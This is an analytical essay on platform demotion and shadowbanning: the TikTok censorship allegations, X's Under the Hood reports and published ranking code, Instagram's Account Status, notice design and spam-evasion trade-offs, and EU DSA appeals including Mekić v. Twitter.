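TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and Oracle said bad weather had caused it. The failure slowed loading, made uploads fail, and made some videos show no views even when people had watched them, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). TikTok said it hadn't changed its moderation rules and had no rule against the name "Epstein" in messages.

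In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight researchers tested the public allegations with data on more than 100,000 videos. They compared posts containing political keywords such as "ice", "alex pretti" and "trump" with posts containing "recipe" or "oscar". If TikTok had blocked political topics, the number of political posts should have fallen much further than the number of others. Posts on every topic dropped to almost zero on 25 January, the day of the outage. Posts about the immigration agency ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of political and non-political videos also fell together and then began to recover.

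This is strong evidence against a large, lasting block on the political topics they studied. But the study, like Ibrahim and Girmay's audit, could miss the suppression of a few posts. If 10,000 posts a day mention ICE and the platform hides 200 of the most critical ones, the total falls by only 2%. The researchers also acknowledge that keyword totals would not reveal a platform suppressing anti-Trump posts while adding pro-Trump ones.

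The study also doesn't settle the dispute about private messages, which the researchers couldn't see. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) describes a prompt telling users that their message might break the community guidelines. Reporters found that some accounts could send the word and others couldn't. A power failure doesn't obviously explain the prompt, but the inconsistency also counts against a simple ban on the word. TikTok said it was still investigating.

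The accusations had only a small effect on use. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the app 130% more often between 22 and 26 January than in the previous 30 days. But the average number of daily users rose by 2%. These figures are weak evidence about trust, because people may keep using an app they distrust if their friends or customers are there.

### Why an innocent platform can't clear itself

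TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm under the new owners. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight researchers, told New Hampshire Public Radio (*Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, 2026) that outsiders could not verify such statements. They would notice if all political content vanished, but probably not a subtle change.

A denial is weak evidence because a guilty platform would probably issue one too. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a platform demotes criticism of the president. An innocent platform would certainly deny this, and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time. After hearing the denial, the user should still put the chance at about 19%. Now suppose independent researchers examine the platform's records, using a test that an innocent platform passes 95% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time. If the platform passes,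 the chance falls below 3%.

Secrecy also prevents authors from learning that the platform did *not* demote them. Suppose 1,000 authors lose reach one week, and the platform demoted 50 of them under one of its rules. If it never tells anyone, all 1,000 have the same reason to suspect demotion. If it reliably notifies the 50, the other 950 can conclude that no such rule was responsible, though learned demotion may still have reduced their reach. The notices reassure them only if they trust the system to report every such demotion, so the platform also needs outside checks. Instagram's Account Status page, which shows users some restrictions on their accounts, could offer this kind of reassurance.

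False accusations carry a further risk, which the eight researchers call the "Suspect's Dividend". If people will accuse a platform of favouring the government whatever it does, the platform has less to lose by actually favouring it. The TikTok data don't test this argument about incentives, but it gives critics a reason to say exactly what they have observed, and platforms a reason to make their innocence easier to show.

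Accusing a platform of shadowbanning can also raise an author's reach. In July 2026 the Instagram creator Apoorva Mudgal was posting from protests in Delhi over an alleged leak of questions from NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools. She announced that "the shadowban has arrived" and asked people to engage with eyewitness reports wherever they found them (Aanchal C, 2026, *What Is Shadowban?*). Her evidence was low reach. If her followers responded, her views would have risen whether or not Instagram had restricted her, so she could not have learned from the rise why her reach had been low.

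### Authors' trust and viewers' trust

Demotion can affect authors and viewers differently because authors want to know whether the platform treated their posts fairly, while viewers want to know whether the feed gives a fair picture. A filter that hides fake investment offers may lead viewers to trust what they see more, while a financial adviser whose honest post it hides by mistake trusts the platform less. The surveys on shadow bans ask people about their own posts, so they provide little evidence about viewers, including the many who rarely post. Among the British TikTok users, 74% posted three times a month or less.

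Viewers may also trust a feed because they haven't noticed that anyone changed it, as Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X suggests. A platform that secretly demoted one party's posts might therefore keep its viewers' trust without deserving it. Conversely, TikTok may have lost trust undeservedly in January because of an outage.

Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that TikTok's new owners could show their neutrality by welcoming academic researchers and hiring respected liberals. Researchers with adequate access could discover bias, so a favourable report from them would be a reason to trust TikTok. Hiring prominent liberals might reassure users, but it would give them much less reason for trust unless those employees could inspect the ranking system and speak publicly about what they found.

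A platform that wants to know whether explanations make demotion more acceptable should test both kinds of trust. It could show volunteers the same demoted post with no explanation, an accurate one or a plausible but false one, and ask each group how fair the decision was. Some volunteers should imagine themselves as the author and others as viewers, and the platform should tell everyone afterwards which explanations were false. If the false explanation raised ratings as much as the accurate one, higher ratings would show that the explanation had reassured people, but not that the decision deserved their trust.

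## Telling people that their posts were demoted

Even with an accurate notice, an author can do little about a demotion if the notice arrives after people have stopped reading the post or doesn't identify which post was demoted. A platform has five main choices to make when it designs a notice.

| Choice | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | The author, viewers, the public | Who can spot a mistake or a pattern |
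| When | At once, after a delay, in a periodic report | Whether the post can still find its audience |
| Level of detail | Each post, the account, totals | Whether the author can tell what caused the demotion |
| Reason | A general policy, a specific rule, the passage at fault | Whether the author knows what to change |
| Next step | Edit, delete, appeal, wait | Whether the author can end the demotion |

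A notice should also describe the effect, because one label can cover very different penalties. X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 lists what X can do to a post labeled "restricted reach". X may rank the post lower among replies, drop it from search, remove it from both main feeds, or let people find it only on the author's profile. A journalist might lose a few readers under the first penalty but loses nearly the whole audience under the last.

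In 2023 Twitter said in *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* that it planned to inform viewers as well as authors by putting publicly visible labels on tweets whose reach it had limited. Readers could then compare cases and point out mistakes. But a wrong label would also mark the author, to every reader, as someone who might have broken a rule, initially the one against hateful conduct. People whose feeds left out the tweet would not see the label.

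Later that year an X designer showed mock-ups of a private alert, which Fortune (2023) described. The alert would appear among the user's notifications, so nobody would have to look for it. But it explained only that the account might contain "sensitive media", a category that ranged from nudity to hateful symbols, so the user would have had to guess which one X meant.

### X's Under the Hood

X launched a monthly report for authors, called Under the Hood, in August 2026 alongside the larger code release. Authors have to fetch it themselves. X wanted people to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to the announcement quoted by Social Media Today.

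| Date in 2026 | What the report covers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| August | The number of posts with each label, and any labels on the account | A random test group |
| September | Also limits required by local law, and the country concerned | All accounts that meet X's conditions |
| From 30 October | Also the affected posts, if fewer than 5% of the month's posts received that label | The same accounts |

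SocialBee's *(November 2) 2026 X (Twitter) updates and news* (2026) describes the September release as open to "all users", but popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026) reports that an account must be at least a year old and have published at least 10 posts in the previous month. Both free and paid accounts can qualify.

In Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026), a web developer in the test group published one of the first reports from the checker. It covered July, when the developer posted 383 times. X had labelled two of those posts as possible spam, with the effect "Post hidden from recommendations to non-followers." The report described the penalty clearly, but it did not identify the two posts or show what made them look like spam, so the developer could not tell what to correct. It came as a JSON file, a format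 meant for computer programs, which Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) also described as hard to read.

The file links to X's general explanation of limited reach, *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited*. In it, X denies limiting posts because of their authors' opinions. It also reserves the right to limit posts it considers "low quality", a term it doesn't define, and to run experiments that reduce some posts' reach.

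The report came too late to affect the posts' reach. X generated it on 8 August, 38 days after the start of the period it covered and eight days after the end. A 30-day label for gibberish applied on 1 July would have expired before X generated the report. According to Engadget, X's January code also removed posts more than a day old from the For You feed. If that limit still applied, even a post from 31 July would have left the feed a week before its author could learn of the label.

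The September addition helps authors direct their complaints. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's explanation that users can see whether X withheld a post after a legal demand, and in which country. An author who learns that a government demanded the restriction can challenge or publicise the demand instead of rewriting the post to satisfy a spam filter.

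### The 5% condition

X's condition for listing individual posts works against people who post rarely and people whom X labels often.

| Posts in the month | Posts with a particular label | Share | Does X list them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 8.3% | No |
| 20 | 1 | 5.0% | No |
| 21 | 1 | 4.8% | Yes |
| 100 | 40 | 40.0% | No |
| 383 | 2 | 0.5% | Yes |

Someone who posts between 10 and 20 times a month qualifies for the report but can never learn from it which of their posts X labelled, because a single post is at least 5% of their total. The person with 40 labelled posts, who has the most to lose, sees only a number.

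A spammer can stay under the 5% limit by adding harmless posts, though X may assume that an account with a high share of labelled posts belongs to a spammer. For example, the spammer could publish four wordings among 96 photographs of sunsets to find out which ones the filter catches. Even if X labelled all four, they would make up only 4% of the month's posts, so X would list them. The long wait for the report probably hinders this spammer more than the 5% limit does.

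X could help occasional authors by listing up to three posts per label, whatever their share. A spammer with thousands of posts would learn very little from three of them.

### Scores of zero without a label

A tool that shows people every label on their posts might still miss some demotions. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, Clayton Bax traces what the August code does when it classifies a reply as spam. If the reply's author has a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments, officials and multilateral organisations, the code skips the label but still sets the reply's ranking score to zero.

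According to Bax, an earlier filter in the check for coordinated spam usually excludes these accounts, so the gap should matter there mainly when the system flags one of their replies further up a thread. The clearer case is a separate check that has no such filter and scores replies in threads where one of the two people involved has more than 15,000 followers. Bax had not seen a report from Under the Hood and could not tell how often either case occurs, though X's code counts the skipped labels. The file on Roboin Blog fits Bax's account because it contains labels but no ranking scores. But it is only one file, and X has changed its code since the version Bax read.

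X may have intended the exemption as a favour, because the label itself can limit a reply. An exempt official might lose less reach than an ordinary user whose reply also scored zero, but could not find out about the zero score. X could keep the exemption and still inform officials by recording every score that its spam checks set to zero and showing that record to the reply's author.

Onyx Digital Intelligence found another exemption in the same code. The check for coordinated spam ignores replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. Limited computing power may justify this exemption, but the exemption determines who gets protection from spam, and users should be able to find it in X's published rules without reading the source code.

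### What the published code lets outsiders check

X presents its code as a form of notice to the public, but it leaves out the main prompts, the instructions that tell its language models what to flag. According to a comment in the code, X excluded them "to reduce gameability of the system". Bax found that X did publish the code for presenting a thread to the model, which includes an instruction never to flag the post that started the thread.

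Researchers had already criticised the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that it gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit. Some of the researchers' complaints no longer hold.

| Complaint about the January code | After the August release |
|---|---|
| X withheld the weights for likes, replies and other actions, citing security | X published the weights |
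| Researchers had the code but no model to run it with | X supplies a small demonstration model, but not the one behind the live feed |
| X disclosed nothing about the data used to train the model | Reports of the release mention no training data |

Global Dating Insights' *X opens more of its ranking algorithm code to the public* lists filters and model configurations among the August additions and notes that people outside X can run parts of the ranking system. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, reports that X replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. Outsiders can see that these rules exist but not how severe a post must be to trigger them.

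Thickstun's main point still holds. The weights show that a 2% chance of a reply adds 0.10 to a post's score, but checking whether X predicted 2% for a particular post requires the live model. Auditors also need to know how often each rule applies, and to whose posts.

According to Social Media Today, Keith Coleman of X suggested that users give a chatbot the code and their account data and ask it what affects their visibility. A chatbot could explain what a label does, but if the user's data include no ranking scores, it can only guess why an unlabelled post did badly. A fluent guess may mislead the user more than no answer would.

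### Instagram's Account Status

Instagram's Account Status page lists the posts that make an account ineligible for recommendation to strangers. The Art Newspaper (2022) reported that in December 2022 the page confirmed the suspicions of the first artists to get the feature, but that they found the decisions subjective. Users can delete a listed post, edit its text or appeal, according to The Art Newspaper's *Invisible by numbers* (2023).

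Telling users which posts were demoted also lets them compare decisions. The Markup's *What to Do If You Think You've Been Shadowbanned on Instagram* (2024) reports that Instagram sometimes treated identical content from different users completely differently. Two people who know only that Instagram has restricted their accounts can't discover this.

The most detailed study of the page is *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026), which surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing videos. Carolina Are, a researcher at the London School of Economics, also posts such videos herself. "Sexy jail" is the dancers' name for the restriction.

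| Did it improve your experience of Instagram? | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices in Account Status | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Being able to appeal | 72% | 22% | 6% |

Most respondents were at least glad to know about the restriction. But many thought Instagram had built the page to protect itself, and one called it "an appeasement strategy". Are calls this *performative transparency*, meaning disclosure that helps a company deflect accusations of secrecy without any real discussion of its decisions.

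The respondents had practical reasons for this view. Instagram didn't alert them, so they had to keep checking a page deep in the app's settings. Are learned of her own restriction from other dancers. The explanations were vague and, in her case, became vaguer. Instagram first told her that her videos "may be" in breach of its guidelines on nudity and sexual activity, and later only that "This decision is based on our guidelines".

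Appeals were slow and left no record. One respondent had waited less than 24 hours for one answer and more than two weeks for another. Several respondents found that Instagram approved a video on appeal and then flagged it again. Carolina Are reports that posting one new video could bring back all her old violations. When she asked a Meta adviser what to do, the adviser suggested she stop posting pole dancing.

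The percentages don't describe Instagram users in general, or even pole dancers. Between May and July 2024, Are recruited respondents mainly through her own account and that of a clothing brand she represents. Of the respondents, 93% were cisgender women, 77% were White and 61% lived in Europe. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and Instagram may have changed the page since then. The question about experience is also a poor measure of whether a notice is useful, since someone who learns that Instagram is hiding her best video may be better informed but less happy.

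The complaints about design are stronger evidence, because anyone can check whether the app sends an alert or keeps a record of appeals. Instagram could add both without relaxing any rules. It could also give a specific reason for each demotion. Its guidelines give see-through clothing as an example of content it may not recommend, so a notice could read: "We stopped recommending this video to people who don't follow you because our system detected see-through clothing at 0:12. Your followers can still see it. You can edit the video or ask for a review."

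### How much notices help spammers

Platforms often object that such detail would help people get around the rules. That is true of some details much more than others.

| What the platform discloses | Use to a spammer | Use to an honest author |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, and the size and length of the penalty | Very little | Knowing what to avoid and when reach will recover |
| That it demoted a particular post | Seeing which wordings fail | Editing the post or asking for a review |
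| The classifier's score for the post | Seeing whether each new wording comes closer to passing | Very little |
| The classifier's prompt | Testing wordings without posting them | Understanding an odd decision |

Disclosing scores is risky because a spammer whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.88 and then to 0.79 knows that the changes are working. A plain yes or no reveals nothing about progress until a version passes. Disclosing the prompt is even riskier, because a spammer with the prompt and a similar language model could test thousands of messages privately and post only those that passed. X therefore has a good reason to withhold the exact text of its prompts, but much less reason to withhold a plain definition of coordinated spam with a few examples.

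Telling people about individual demotions gives a bulk spammer less new information than it might seem. Suppose a spammer posts two versions of an advertisement 500 times each, and the first averages 40 views while the second averages 4. Even without notice, the spammer can conclude that the filter probably catches the second version. A journalist with a single post about a hospital closure can't run that test, so secrecy hurts the journalist more than the spammer.

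There is little direct evidence on how much notices increase evasion. In August X published the weights it had withheld in January "for security reasons". This suggests that X came to see the risk as tolerable, but it doesn't measure the effect on spam, and weights are less useful to spammers than prompts. In the Facebook study of deleted comments, people who got a warning later broke fewer rules, although some may only have learned to avoid detection.

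Vague notices don't prevent evasion either. One of Are's respondents got around Instagram's restriction by archiving a flagged post and restoring it later, without needing to know what the classifier had detected.

An experiment like the one suggested earlier for Facebook, with notices for a random half of the demoted authors, could settle the question.

### Delays, categories and auditors

Until someone runs that experiment, platforms can limit the risk and still give authors useful notices, for example by delaying them. A spammer who gets an answer within ten minutes can revise a message 144 times a day, while a one-day delay allows only one revision. The spammer can still test many versions at once, so a delay slows down what they learn but doesn't stop it. Delays also hurt people who post about current events. The nurse in the earlier example, whose clinic was staying open late for one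 week, would have needed a notice within hours. Platforms should therefore delay notices only under rules against spam and similar abuse.

Platforms can also give reasons by category, which reveals little about how detection works. The category has to be narrow enough for the post's author to act on. "See-through clothing" is narrow enough, but "based on our guidelines" is too broad, as is "sensitive media" if it covers both nudity and hateful symbols.

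A platform could also show its prompts, thresholds and error rates to independent auditors without publishing them. The auditors could sample 1,000 posts whose scores the platform had cut and count how many of the authors it had told. This check would find the unlabelled zero scores that Bax describes, if they occur in practice. But an auditor's report a year later won't help the nurse reach parents this week, so audits should supplement notices to authors instead of replacing them.

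The best default is for the platform to tell authors promptly which post it demoted, under which rule, and with what effect. The platform can delay notices about spam and share its prompts and scores only with auditors.

### When there is no rule to report

Notifying people in these ways doesn't work when a model has learned to demote certain posts, because no rule was applied and there is no decision to report. Thickstun told Engadget that ranking decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers may not understand.

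According to PPC Land, Jesse Colombo ran a test in October 2024 by posting the same text on X with and without a link. The post with the link got 3,670 views and the one without it got 65,400. One pair of posts is weak evidence because reach varies so much. But if the ranking model alone caused the gap, a report on labels would not have shown it.

A platform could instead tell authors where a post lost its audience. Suppose X told the journalist that the hospital post had no labels and had been a candidate for 2,000 feeds but appeared in 140, compared with 400 for the journalist's typical post. The journalist would learn that the ranker had left the post out unusually often. If the post had appeared in 400 feeds and hardly anyone had opened it, lack of interest would be the likelier explanation. The figures would rule out some wrong guesses, but they wouldn't explain why the ranker left the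 post out, which early readers' reactions may have influenced.

For the public, the platform could publish reach by topic, language and size of account, before and after each change to the model. Differences in reach alone can't show whether the ranker is at fault, because people may prefer some topics. The platform should therefore also publish how well its predictions match what readers do. These figures are invented:

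| Topic | Predicted replies per 1,000 views | Actual replies per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Local news | 10 | 20 |
| Sport | 20 | 20 |
| Celebrities | 25 | 20 |

Readers reply equally often to all three, but the model underestimates how often they reply to local news. At X's August weight of 5 for a reply, a typical local news post gets 0.05 from the reply part of its score instead of the 0.10 an accurate prediction would give. To measure this error fairly, the platform would have to show readers a small random sample of posts. Otherwise it would see reactions only to posts the model had already ranked highly.

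A ranker that rewards replies will give little reach to topics that people read about carefully but seldom discuss, even if its predictions are accurate. Published reach figures would let people see this and argue about the ranker's weights. Figures for broad categories can also hide losses within them. "Health" might keep its overall reach while posts about abortion lost half of theirs, so researchers need to be able to request narrower breakdowns than the platform publishes.

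## Appealing a demotion

X launched its monthly report by choice and could withdraw it at any time. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to notify users whose posts they restrict, and it lets users challenge the decision with the platform, with an independent body or in court.

### From the notice to the courts

Suppose the journalist with the hospital post lives in Utrecht, and X labels the post as spam and hides it from people who don't follow the account. Article 17 of the DSA requires X to send the journalist a *statement of reasons*. Leerssen points out that the platform must send it without being asked. The statement must describe the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or rule X thinks the post broke, and how to challenge the decision. Recital 55, in the law's explanatory preamble, names demotion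 in ranking and shadow banning as such restrictions.

Article 20 then gives the journalist at least six months to complain to X free of charge. X can't use software alone to decide the complaint, and it must lift the restriction if the complaint shows that the post broke no rule. Under Article 21, the journalist can also take the dispute to a body certified by a national regulator, but that body's decisions don't bind X. A court can issue a binding order, but going to court takes more time and money.

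Each step becomes harder if X never sends the statement.

| Step | What the author gets | If the platform never told the author |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The rule, the facts and the effect | The author has to discover the demotion some other way |
| Internal complaint | A review that involves a person | The six months don't start to run, but the complaint form may show no decision to challenge |
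| Dispute body | An independent opinion | The author can't say which decision the body should review |
| Court | A binding order, and perhaps damages | The author has to prove that the demotion happened |

### Which losses of reach count

Article 17 applies when a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or incompatible with its terms and conditions. A ranking model's prediction that a post will get few replies is not such a judgement, so learned demotion almost certainly falls outside the article.

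Article 27 covers ranking in general. A platform's terms must explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender system, which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change those parameters if the platform lets them. As Onyx Digital Intelligence notes, the platform doesn't have to disclose every parameter or the algorithm itself. The journalist could therefore learn from X's terms that predicted replies help a post, but not that X predicted few replies to this one.

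| Why the post reached fewer people | Does Article 17 require a statement? |
|---|---|
| A classifier labelled it as spam | Yes, unless it was deceptive advertising posted in bulk |
| It came close to breaking a rule | Disputable |
| It was the author's third post competing for the same feed | Almost certainly not, because the cut applies whatever the post says |
| The ranking model predicted few replies | Almost certainly not |

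Borderline content is the hardest case because a platform could argue that it owes no statement of reasons when a post broke no rule. That argument would exempt much of what Meta says it demotes. But Article 14 requires platforms to describe in their terms any restrictions on users' content, and the DSA defines content moderation to include measures that affect visibility. If a platform's terms say that it limits clickbait, a clickbait post conflicts with those terms even if the platform leaves it online. This is the better reading because otherwise a company could avoid Article 17 by calling its rules "guidelines".

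Clayton Bax of Onyx Digital Intelligence argues that X owes EU users a statement when it labels a reply as spam and sets its ranking score to zero. By the same logic, an official whose reply gets the zero score without the label should also receive a statement.

### Mekić v. Twitter

The Dutch legal academic Danny Mekić tested these rights in court. On 11 October 2023 Mekić, a paying X subscriber with about 20,000 followers, shared a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X's automated system flagged the post, which contained the term "child porn". Two days later other users told Mekić they couldn't find the account.

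Under the restriction, X stopped suggesting Mekić's account to people who wanted to mention it and removed his posts from search results. It also kept his posts out of the feeds of people who didn't follow him. He might never have learned about the effect on feeds if the restriction had not also been visible in search.

X's complaint channels didn't help Mekić. He told the court that one contact form showed no restriction on his account and that another returned an error when he tried to contest a shadow ban. He emailed X twice, got an automatic reply, and on 24 October filed a claim himself under the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles cross-border disputes worth up to €5,000. He asked for a statement of reasons, a working contact point, declarations that X had broken its contract and the law, and $1.87 of his subscription fee.

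In January 2024, X's lawyers wrote that the post had not broken any rule and that X had lifted the restriction. X still contested the claims, but the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected its main arguments on 5 July.

| X's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The case was too complex for small claims | The limit concerns the money at stake, not the difficulty |
| Mekić could still use X's main functions | He was entitled to expect the functions he had lost |
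| X's terms let it stop any part of a paid service at any time | Such open-ended terms are unfair to consumers, so X couldn't rely on them |
| X had restricted an account, while Article 17 covers "specific information" | Reducing the visibility of a whole account also reduces that of each post |
| Three messages had explained the measure | X couldn't show that one of them arrived, and none met the requirements |
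| X was too big to send such explanations | X hadn't shown this, and the DSA places extra duties on large platforms |

The court declared that X had broken its contract, awarded Mekić the $1.87 plus €162.43 in costs, and ordered X to give him a proper contact point or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. It also found that X had breached Article 17, but refused to declare this formally because Mekić by then knew the reasons for the restriction and had not claimed any harm from the breach. It rejected his request for a statement of reasons on similar grounds. Some summaries, including *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), miss the distinction between finding a breach and formally declaring it.

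The refusal weakens the ruling as a deterrent. A platform could ignore Article 17, explain itself only after the user sues, and then argue that the user no longer needs a remedy. Mekić's case was also unusually easy to prove, because X admitted both the restriction and the mistake. Leerssen warns that users who suspect a subtler demotion in a feed may struggle to prove it.

A Belgian case shows that secret demotion can be expensive for a platform. In June 2024 the appeal court in Ghent ruled on a dispute between Meta and Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament (Hof van beroep Gent, 2024). Leerssen reports that Vandendriessche won €27,279.03 for wrongful and undisclosed limits on his visibility. The events predated the Digital Services Act, so the award rested on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law.

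### Asking for the records

Mekić also used the GDPR, which gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. This right is useful to someone who only suspects a demotion, because they can request their records without first identifying a decision.

In July 2024 the Amsterdam court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to disclose Mekić's labels, his "reputation scores" and his entries in Guano, X's internal log of moderation actions. X would owe €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. According to Pinsent Masons, X offered some of the information if Mekić signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. A court upheld the penalties in March 2025.

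X later released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, claiming that they contained trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the originals and ruled in April 2026 that X had to disclose most of them. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the court rejected X's warning that people could use the labels to get around its systems, because X couldn't say how showing Mekić his own labels would lead to that. The court did let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, though not the dates, because bot operators could learn from the times how quickly X's systems react.

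This is a useful test of the claim that disclosure helps spammers. Judges examined each type of record and found that only the exact times posed a concrete risk. However, the records concerned a single user, and some of the spam labels were out of date. The result matches *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion that Irion, Leerssen and Metikos prepared for the appeal. Leerssen therefore took part in this dispute as well as commenting on the first.

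Mekić had received only about 10% of his data by the time of the appeal ruling, two and a half years after the restriction, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The ruling took effect at once, but state secretary Claudia van Bruggen told parliament that the Dutch government was leaving its enforcement to the parties (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, 2026). The Dutch consumer and market regulator, ACM, had already turned down Mekić's request to act against X. Van Bruggen explained that ACM may give a complaint lower priority if a civil court is already handling the dispute. Suing a platform may therefore make it harder to get a regulator's help.

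A data request also can't recover data that a platform hasn't kept. X's published code stores ranking scores for only three minutes, so unless X logs them elsewhere, a request would reveal labels but not low scores.

### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users had appealed internally since the DSA took effect. This is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. The figures also combine demotions with removals and suspensions.

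Independent bodies reverse a larger share. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not X. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content. For posts that the platform had removed, the cases most relevant to authors, the rate was 52%. In many of the other cases, users wanted the platform to take down someone else's post.

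In another 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. If these count as wins, users won 88% of all decisions, but the centre had looked at the content and found the platform wrong in only 17% of them. The decisions aren't binding, so a default ruling may change nothing for the user, and platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions.

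We can learn almost nothing about demotion from these figures, because the centre began accepting disputes about it only in March 2026. A reviewer can decide whether a deleted photograph breaks a rule on nudity by looking at it. To judge a demotion, the reviewer also needs the platform's records, especially if the platform replies that it applied no rule.

The centre takes 65 days on average to decide a case. That may be acceptable for someone whose whole account has lost reach, but not for the nurse with the measles post. A successful appeal would help her more if the platform also had to give her next post about the clinic some extra reach.

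### What platforms report

Platforms must also send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026, its front page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The most common restrictions were disabling access, removal and "other", and the page showed no total for demotions.

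We can learn little about speech moderation from either number. Maynard, in *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, shows that a few marketplaces account for most of the filings, and that Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions a month for products it has delisted.

The social media filings have serious gaps. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the platforms' transparency reports for the second half of 2025. The two sources should give about the same number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules.

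| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

X files statements only about illegal content. It classed nearly all of its roughly 220,000 statements as concerning synthetic media. It also reported that it made practically all of those decisions without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X would not file a statement about an action like the one against Mekić's account, so outsiders can't use the database to check whether it notified the users concerned. The missing statements don't prove that it failed to, because informing a user and filing a copy are separate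 duties.

The information on automation is no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet they marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* had pointed out the same mismatch in 2025. Many statements also arrive late. The median delay was 31 days for X and 18 for TikTok, although the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay".

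The database may be partly at fault. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) finds that the database's categories overlap and often don't match the rules in platforms' terms, which may push companies towards catch-all answers. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), even a complete entry doesn't record what was allegedly wrong with the content separately from the rule and the penalty. A researcher could count how many posts a platform demoted for "misinformation", but couldn't tell whether the nurse's accurate post was among them.

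The Commission could fix the most basic problem by comparing the two sources automatically and asking for an explanation when they differ by millions. It could also publish a separate count of demotions for each platform. A large platform that publicly lists the content it demotes but reports no demotions would then stand out.

### What regulators have enforced

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over its blue checkmark, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, but not for hiding demotions from users. On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended an older investigation to how X handles the risks created by its recommender system. That investigation could lead X to change what its feed promotes without giving any author an explanation.

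The Commission's case against Meta is more relevant because, as Leerssen notes, it covers the duty to explain restrictions and the ways users can challenge the demotion of political content. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram don't let users add explanations or evidence when they appeal. If so, the nurse couldn't tell Meta that she was reassuring parents about a vaccine, which is what a reviewer would most need to know. A company can answer preliminary findings before the Commission decides.

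Private organisations have also gone to court over ranking. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to its algorithmic feed after they had chosen a chronological one. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) summarises the case. Meta appealed, and the appeal court gave its own judgment in March 2026, so the first ruling isn't final. The case matters for learned demotion because a chronological feed lets followers see posts that a ranking model would have placed too low for them to notice, although the author still gets no explanation.

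### The United States and China

American law starts from the platform's rights. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court sent back challenges to Florida and Texas laws to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

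The majority's distinction is close to the one between rule-based and learned demotion, but it has the opposite effect. In the EU, a platform that demotes posts under its own rules must explain why, while one that merely follows users' behaviour has to say little. In the United States, having its own rules gives a platform its strongest argument against regulation.

Florida's law would have required platforms to notify users of shadow bans and give a thorough rationale. In 2022, a federal appeals court blocked the requirement to explain because of the burden on platforms. The Supreme Court later returned the case for further review. Other states have instead tried to make companies report on their policies. California agreed in 2025 to stop enforcing parts of such a law after X won a ruling against it. X has also sued over a New York law passed in December 2024. Even if these laws survive,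 they don't entitle an author to an explanation of a particular demotion.

In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, asked the public for examples of "censorship" by technology platforms, including shadow bans. The request may help the agency find deceptive practices, such as a company denying a restriction it had applied. But it gives users no right to notice or an appeal. It also lets the government pressure companies over which speech they demote, even if the agency never brings a case.

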